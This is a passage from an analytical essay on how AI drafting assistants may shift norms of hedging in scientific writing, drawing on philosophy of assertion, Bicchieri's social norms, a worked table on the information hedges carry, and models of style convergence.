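The closest evidence on hedging in speech is a few words on Anderson and colleagues' list. In the podcasts, "crucial", which adds emphasis, became 25% less common, while "significant" became 17% more common. The adjective "potential", which often weakens a claim, became 12% less common, but that change could be chance. In biomedical abstracts, both "crucial" and "potential" became more common after ChatGPT's release. The podcast changes are mixed, and so few words provide almost no evidence about hedging as a whole.

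Counting hedges in speech is harder than counting "delve". Yakura and colleagues record only whether a word appears in an episode, which works for rare words. But the average episode lasts almost an hour, and nearly everyone says "maybe" or "I think" at least once, so a study of hedges would have to count them per thousand words.

A study of hedging in speech would also have to recognise hedges correctly. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) gives the example of an interview in which the investor Ray Dalio begins a long, rambling sentence with "I think for everyone and for me". A word list classed the sentence as emphatic because it contains "everyone", although "I think" presents the whole sentence as his opinion. Changes in transcription software could also create a false trend. Yakura and colleagues found a sudden rise in "um" in YouTube's transcripts from about May 2020. They think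 it came from a new transcription model, so they transcribed all their recordings with one program.

The picture game could provide a direct test. Researchers could have the chatbot describe blurred pictures, randomly making it say "this is a dog" to some players and "this might be a dog" to others, then count the hedges when players describe new pictures alone. People may be less willing to drop "might" than to swap "mug" for "cup", because dropping "might" changes what they are claiming. A second session weeks later would show whether any effect lasts.

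## How people learn when to hedge, and what AI drafting changes

Even if assistants never change how people talk, they could change how much doubt editors, supervisors and reviewers expect writers to express. Such an expectation is a norm. In *Epistemic Normativity and Social Norms*, Graham writes that scientists use the word "norm" for what people usually do, while philosophers use it for what people ought to do. Hedge counts describe what writers usually do. An epistemic norm is a rule about what people ought to say, do or think to reach true beliefs and avoid error.

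### What a plain statement commits a writer to

The most debated epistemic norm governs assertion, the act of stating that something is so. In *Knowing and asserting*, the philosopher Timothy Williamson (1996) asked what would follow if assertion had rules, as chess does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, his answer is that people must assert only what they know. On this view, asserting without knowing is like giving an order without the authority to do so.

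Everyday conversation supports the rule. "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, although it could be true. "How do you know?" is a fair challenge to a plain statement, even if the speaker never mentioned knowing. A speaker with no good answer usually retreats to "I think" or "probably". Many people find it wrong to state flatly, before a lottery draw, that a particular ticket will lose, however poor its chances.

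Critics find Williamson's rule too strict. Some would require only that a claim be true, and others only that it be reasonable to believe. If a chemist reports a well-supported result that later proves false, some of Williamson's defenders say the chemist broke the rule but had a good excuse. Sanford Goldberg proposes a standard that varies with context and depends partly on what the people involved can reasonably take one another to believe, so a textbook and a conference talk could have different standards.

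Benton and van Elswyk (2020) argue in *Hedged Assertion* that a hedge weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim by conveying that the speaker does not know it to be true. This would explain why people can say "Jane, I believe, left the party, but I don't know that she did", while "Jane, I believe, left the party; indeed, I know that she did" sounds odd. Van Elswyk argues in *Hedging in discourse* that a plain sentence signals by default that the speaker knows, and that a hedge overrides this signal. In *Hedged testimony*, van Elswyk argues that a hedge also changes what the hearer is justified in believing on the speaker's word. These accounts concern shields such as "probably", not approximators such as "largely".

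When an AI assistant deletes "probably", the author becomes answerable for a stronger claim, and readers get a reason to believe it that the author never meant to give them. An unneeded hedge doesn't break Williamson's rule, which forbids some plain statements but never requires one. It still misleads readers, though, by understating what the author knows.

### Rules that rest on expectations

Williamson's rule does not explain why anyone would follow it when a bolder claim would attract more attention. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, explains social norms by what people expect of one another. The opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, gives a formal definition. Applied to the rule that authors should hedge claims their evidence does not establish, it requires that enough people in a field:

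1. know the rule and the kind of text it applies to;
2. prefer to follow it, provided that they believe enough colleagues follow it and also believe that enough colleagues expect them to.

For some people the second belief has to include the risk of a penalty, such as a rejected paper.

Bicchieri distinguishes social norms, which often require people to give something up, from conventions such as driving on the right, which suit everyone once others follow them. Hedging seems to involve both. How often physicists write "may" is mostly a convention, but an author who gives up a bold claim loses attention to rivals who do not. *Epistemic Norms as Social Norms* (2019) uses Bicchieri's account to explain why it can be rational to cooperate in the search for knowledge.

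People also sometimes judge whether their colleagues follow a norm from its visible results, and Bicchieri points out that they will draw the wrong conclusion if something else produced those results. A student who reads fifty flatly worded abstracts may infer that fifty teams thought such wording acceptable, when AI assistants had removed hedges without some of the authors noticing. In the extreme case, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, most people privately dislike a practice but each believes that the others approve. Every researcher in a field could prefer more cautious wording, yet take the published papers as proof that colleagues don't.

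### Reading, correction and written rules

Newcomers learn to hedge partly by reading. Hubarava and Ineichen describe scientific writing as self-referential, because later authors learn to write abstracts from those already published. Textbooks hedge much less than research articles do, so students who move from textbooks to articles have to learn to hedge more.

Reading also teaches more about what to do than what to avoid. Bicchieri notes that people rarely see the behaviour a norm forbids, so newcomers often learn prohibitions by trial and error. Published papers don't include the claims that a supervisor crossed out. A student learns which claims are too strong when a supervisor changes "proves" to "suggests" in a draft, or when a reviewer writes that the data do not support the conclusion.

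Some institutions write down their rules for hedging, as the IPCC and the US intelligence agencies do with their scales of likelihood. Their staff can look up what "likely" means, and their editors can cite a rule when they correct a draft.

AI drafting can change what people read as soon as their colleagues start using assistants. The corrections they get change only if the people who correct their drafts also use assistants or come to expect something different. A written scale for expressing uncertainty stays the same until a committee revises it, though authors may ignore it.

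Drafting with an AI assistant can also reduce a writer's practice in hedging. A doctoral student used to have to choose between "shows" and "suggests" and then defend the choice, but can now accept a sentence in which the assistant has already chosen. Bicchieri argues that people often follow norms automatically, prompted by cues in a situation, and a student who has rarely made the choice may have few such cues to rely on.

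### The argument in steps

These accounts of learning suggest how AI drafting could change the norm:

1. Assistants shift the certainty of the texts they edit in a consistent direction.
2. The shift survives the writers' own editing.
3. Newcomers learn how much to hedge from the resulting texts.
4. Nothing else corrects the shift.
5. Therefore, the norm for expressing doubt changes.

AI drafting does not consistently reduce hedging. The models that Belem and colleagues tested on abstracts mostly raised certainty, but GPT-6 Astra added doubts when preparing paragraphs for peer review, and the trend in hedging has not shifted the same way in every field.

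The argument only needs AI drafting to shift hedging in a consistent direction within each field, because newcomers mostly read papers in their own field. If chemists mainly asked AI for polishing and economists for help with reviewers' objections, chemistry papers could lose hedges while economics papers gained them. If both habits were common in the same field, the number of hedges might not change, but readers would learn less from each one.

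### What a hedge tells a reader

Suppose writers make 200 claims, 100 weakly supported and 100 strongly supported, and hedge 80 of the weak ones and 20 of the strong ones. A reader can then infer that a hedged claim is four times as likely to be weak as strong, and that an unhedged claim is four times as likely to be strong as weak.

The fourth row of the table shows what happens if the claims pass through tools with different habits. Each of the two tools above it handles half of the weak claims and half of the strong ones.

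| What the tool does | Hedged: weak / strong | Bare: weak / strong | A hedge favours "weak" by | A bare claim favours "strong" by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 / 20 | 20 / 80 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Deletes half of all hedges | 40 / 10 | 60 / 90 | 4 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Hedges half of all bare claims | 90 / 60 | 10 / 40 | 1.5 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Half the claims go through each tool | 65 / 35 | 35 / 65 | 1.9 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
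| Deletes hedges from strong claims only | 80 / 0 | 20 / 100 | Always weak | 5 to 1 |

A reader who guesses that every hedged claim is weak and every unhedged one strong is correct for 80% of the original claims. This falls to 65% after a careless tool either deletes or adds hedges. The loss is larger when measured in bits. Whether a claim is hedged gives about 0.28 bits of information about its strength in the original texts, but only about 0.09 bits, a third as much, after either tool. The two tools do equal damage because both change hedges without regard to the evidence.

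When writers use both tools, 100 of the 200 claims still have a hedge, so a lexicon count would be unchanged, but the reader's guesses would again be right only 65% of the time. The tool in the last row removes a fifth of the hedges and raises the reader's success to 90%. We therefore can't tell from the count alone whether the reader's guesses have become more or less accurate.

The ratios also apply when most claims are strong. The reader starts with the odds that a claim is strong before seeing its wording, then multiplies them by the ratio in the table. In a journal where 90% of claims are strong, the starting odds are 9 to 1, and a bare claim raises them to 36 to 1. With the hedge-deleting tool, they rise only to 13.5 to 1, so about one bare claim in 15 is weak, up from one in 37. A reader who knows about the tool can trust bare claims less, but cannot tell which ones originally had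 a hedge.

### Edits that nobody notices

Whether writers catch these changes depends on what they know about the subject and what they risk if the text is wrong. Clinicians, who had met the patient, corrected drafts in both directions, while the volunteers in the political writing study left most AI paragraphs as they were. Deleted hedges are also harder to spot than added ones, because a sentence like "the treatment reduces pain" shows no sign that "may" was removed. Authors who compare the edited version with their draft will probably restore more deleted hedges than those who read only the edited version.

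The premise therefore looks stronger for deleted hedges than for added ones, though no experiment has compared how often writers notice the two kinds of edit. Some of the edits that writers keep will also be improvements.

### A model of writers and a shared assistant

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, built a mathematical model of what happens when many people keep writing with the same assistant. It treats each author's style as a set of proportions, such as how often the author uses one construction rather than another. At each step, the author's style moves part of the way towards a blend of their own preferred style and the assistant's. In the simplest version the assistant never changes, and the author settles at

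*s* = (1 − *λ*)*r* + *λq*

where *r* is the style the author prefers, *q* is the assistant's style, and *λ* is how strongly the author conforms, from 0 to 1.

Suppose we consider only the share of claims an author hedges. One author prefers to hedge 20% and another 60%, while the assistant hedges 30%. If both authors move halfway toward the assistant's rate (*λ* = 0.5), they settle at 25% and 45%. The gap between them halves, and their average falls from 40% to 35%.

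In the second version, developers keep updating the assistant on what the authors write. The assistant settles at 40%, the average of the authors' preferences, and the authors settle at 30% and 50%. Their average returns to 40%, but they remain 20 points apart. Thejaswi and colleagues prove that, if all authors conform equally, this feedback shifts the style they converge toward without changing how far apart their styles are.

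In the third version, each author has a personal assistant. If each assistant learns only from its own user, both authors keep their preferred style. In simulations of 100 authors, the average difference between authors was three times as large with full personalisation as with none.

The researchers then let authors choose how much to conform. Let *b* be the benefit of writing in the standard style, *c* the cost of abandoning one's own, and *θ* the value of standing out from others. If all authors are alike and *b* is more than twice *θ*, the level each one chooses and the level that would be best for the group are

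chosen *λ* = (*b* − *θ*) / (*b* − *θ* + *c*)

best *λ* = (*b* − 2*θ*) / (*b* − 2*θ* + *c*)

With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *θ* = 1, each author moves two-thirds of the way to the assistant's style, but moving halfway would be best for the group. Authors go too far because they ignore the harm to others: each time someone adopts the standard style, everyone else has one fewer distinctive colleague to stand out against. If standing out has no value, authors move only as far as is best for the group, and the convergence is just useful standardisation.

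The result depends on strong assumptions. The payoffs follow a particular formula, each author differs from the assistant independently of the others, and the simulations use invented settings. Thejaswi et al. also leave out colleagues, reviewers, disciplinary norms and the papers that authors read. The model does not represent evidence, so it cannot distinguish a justified hedge from an empty one.

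### When newcomers learn from assisted text

Authors' preferences are also fixed in the model, which is unrealistic for newcomers, who are still forming theirs. Suppose instead that each new cohort of researchers adopts the average hedging rate of the previous cohort's papers as its preference, then writes with an assistant that hedges 30% of claims. If the first cohort prefers to hedge 40% of claims and each cohort's papers end up halfway between its preference and the assistant's rate, the hedging rate falls to 35%, then 32.5%, then about 31%, and approaches 30%. An experienced author with a fixed preference of 40% would stay at 35%.

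In practice the change would be slower, because newcomers also read older papers. Suppose 40% of a student's reading dates from after ChatGPT's release, assistants edited half of that, and the edits removed a quarter of the hedges. The student would see only 5% fewer hedges. Researchers who use AI may read a slightly higher share of recent text. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* found that the works they cite became about 0.38 years newer on average, compared with those cited by similar researchers who had not adopted it.

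Reading also gives newcomers only part of what Bicchieri's definition requires, because it shows them how colleagues write but not what colleagues would object to. A student who sees many unhedged claims in print may still hedge after one harsh review. To measure the change directly, researchers could ask supervisors and reviewers which wordings they would object to, and which they think their colleagues would. A wide gap between the two sets of answers would suggest pluralistic ignorance.

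### How assisted text trains later models

Assisted papers can also influence later assistants, because developers train models partly on scientific text. In the example of successive cohorts, suppose developers also update the assistant after each cohort, giving equal weight to its old style and the new papers. Hedging then settles at about 33%, because the assistant moves towards the writers while they move towards it. Hedging falls less than it would if the assistant never changed, but the final rate depends only on where the writers and the assistant started and how fast each adapts, not on the strength of the evidence.

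Thejaswi and colleagues cite research on model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on generated data lose the rarer parts of the original data. If this happened to hedging, models would probably first lose unusual expressions of doubt found in only a few specialisms.

So far, developers' choices seem to matter more than the feedback loop between published text and AI models. GPT-5 no longer used "delve" unusually often, although the word had spread through papers, and GPT-6 Astra added caveats even though hedging in machine-learning abstracts had declined for years. A single release can change how an assistant writes much faster than published text could.

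### What pushes back

Even weak correction would limit the change. Suppose reviewers bring each cohort's papers halfway back to the original 40%, while the assistant stays at 30%. Hedging then settles at about 37% instead of 30%. A norm will change substantially only if correction is weak compared with the assistant's influence, and the strength of each will differ between fields.

Written rules can help editors correct AI drafts, but only if the editors apply them. For example, an editor can compare an IPCC draft with the panel's table of likelihood terms and restore a "likely" that an assistant removed.

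Outside criticism can help too, as the fall in overstated press releases after the study by Sumner and colleagues suggests.

Reviewers are the most important source of correction in research, and there is some evidence that polished prose does not easily fool them. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, December 2025), researchers at Cornell and Berkeley tested whether complex writing still goes with good work. They used the Flesch formula to score preprints posted since the start of 2023, then checked which had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance among papers with them.

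The same reversal appeared when the team measured promotional language or syllables per word. It also appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 ICLR 2024 submissions, so those reviewers were not simply rewarding complicated prose.

The study does not establish cause. Publication is a rough measure of quality, and preprints posted in 2024 had little time to be published, although the team adjusted for month and field. Among assisted papers, complexity may also mainly reflect how much of the text an assistant wrote. If so, the result would mean that researchers with weaker papers relied more on assistants, not that complexity itself had become a bad sign.

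In an interview for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers article *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question*, researcher Mathijs De Vaan says that evaluators now face more papers, including weak ones "that look really good on the outside". His team warns that editors may start to rely on an author's reputation or university instead, which would hurt the newcomers whom AI language help was supposed to benefit.

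*Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found a similar pattern in written proposals on an online job platform. Before LLMs, good proposals were a sign of effort, and hired workers who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. After LLMs arrived, employers' choices depended much less on the quality of the proposals. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, better ones came from workers who put in less effort.

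Hedges may hold up better as signals than polished prose, because they never depended on effort. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) cites three qualities that make a signal more credible: it is hard to fake, it can be verified, and it requires some sacrifice. Complex prose used to be hard to fake, but anyone could always type "may". A hedge was informative because authors chose it and had to answer for the claim. They still have to answer for it when AI drafts the text, but an author who lets an assistant choose the hedges no longer uses them to report a judgement.

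Reviewers who use AI may push writers in a different direction, since AI reviewers tend to penalise scattered hedges and reward stated limits. If a field relied on AI reviewers, its writers might keep stating their limitations but stop using "may" in individual claims.

### Whether the lost hedges mattered

A supporter of AI editing could accept every premise and still welcome the result. Many hedges were empty or evasive, and hedging had been declining in many fields for decades without AI assistants. If assistants mainly cut redundant hedges, such as the "possibly" in "may possibly", the new norm could be better than the old one. In the last row of the table, only unjustified hedges disappear, and readers learn more.

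To argue that AI drafting removes only empty hedges, a supporter would have to show that an assistant's deletions depend on the evidence. An assistant editing one sentence at a time has little chance to judge the evidence. Most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested also strengthened the majority of tentative claims, which is hard to explain as the removal of empty hedges alone. The argument may be stronger for ministerial statements and committee reports, where a softening word often protects an official rather than marking doubt.

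Whether a fall in hedging would count as a change in the norm depends on the kind of norm. On Williamson's account, researchers who stated things they did not know would be breaking the rule, however common the practice became. On Bicchieri's, the norm would disappear if too few people still preferred to follow it even when they expected others to. On Goldberg's, the standard can change. If authors and readers all took for granted that assistants strip "probably" from abstracts, an unhedged sentence there might no longer imply that the author knows the claim is true. Authors would then need another way to mark the findings they were sure of, such as the separate confidence ratings that the IPCC uses.
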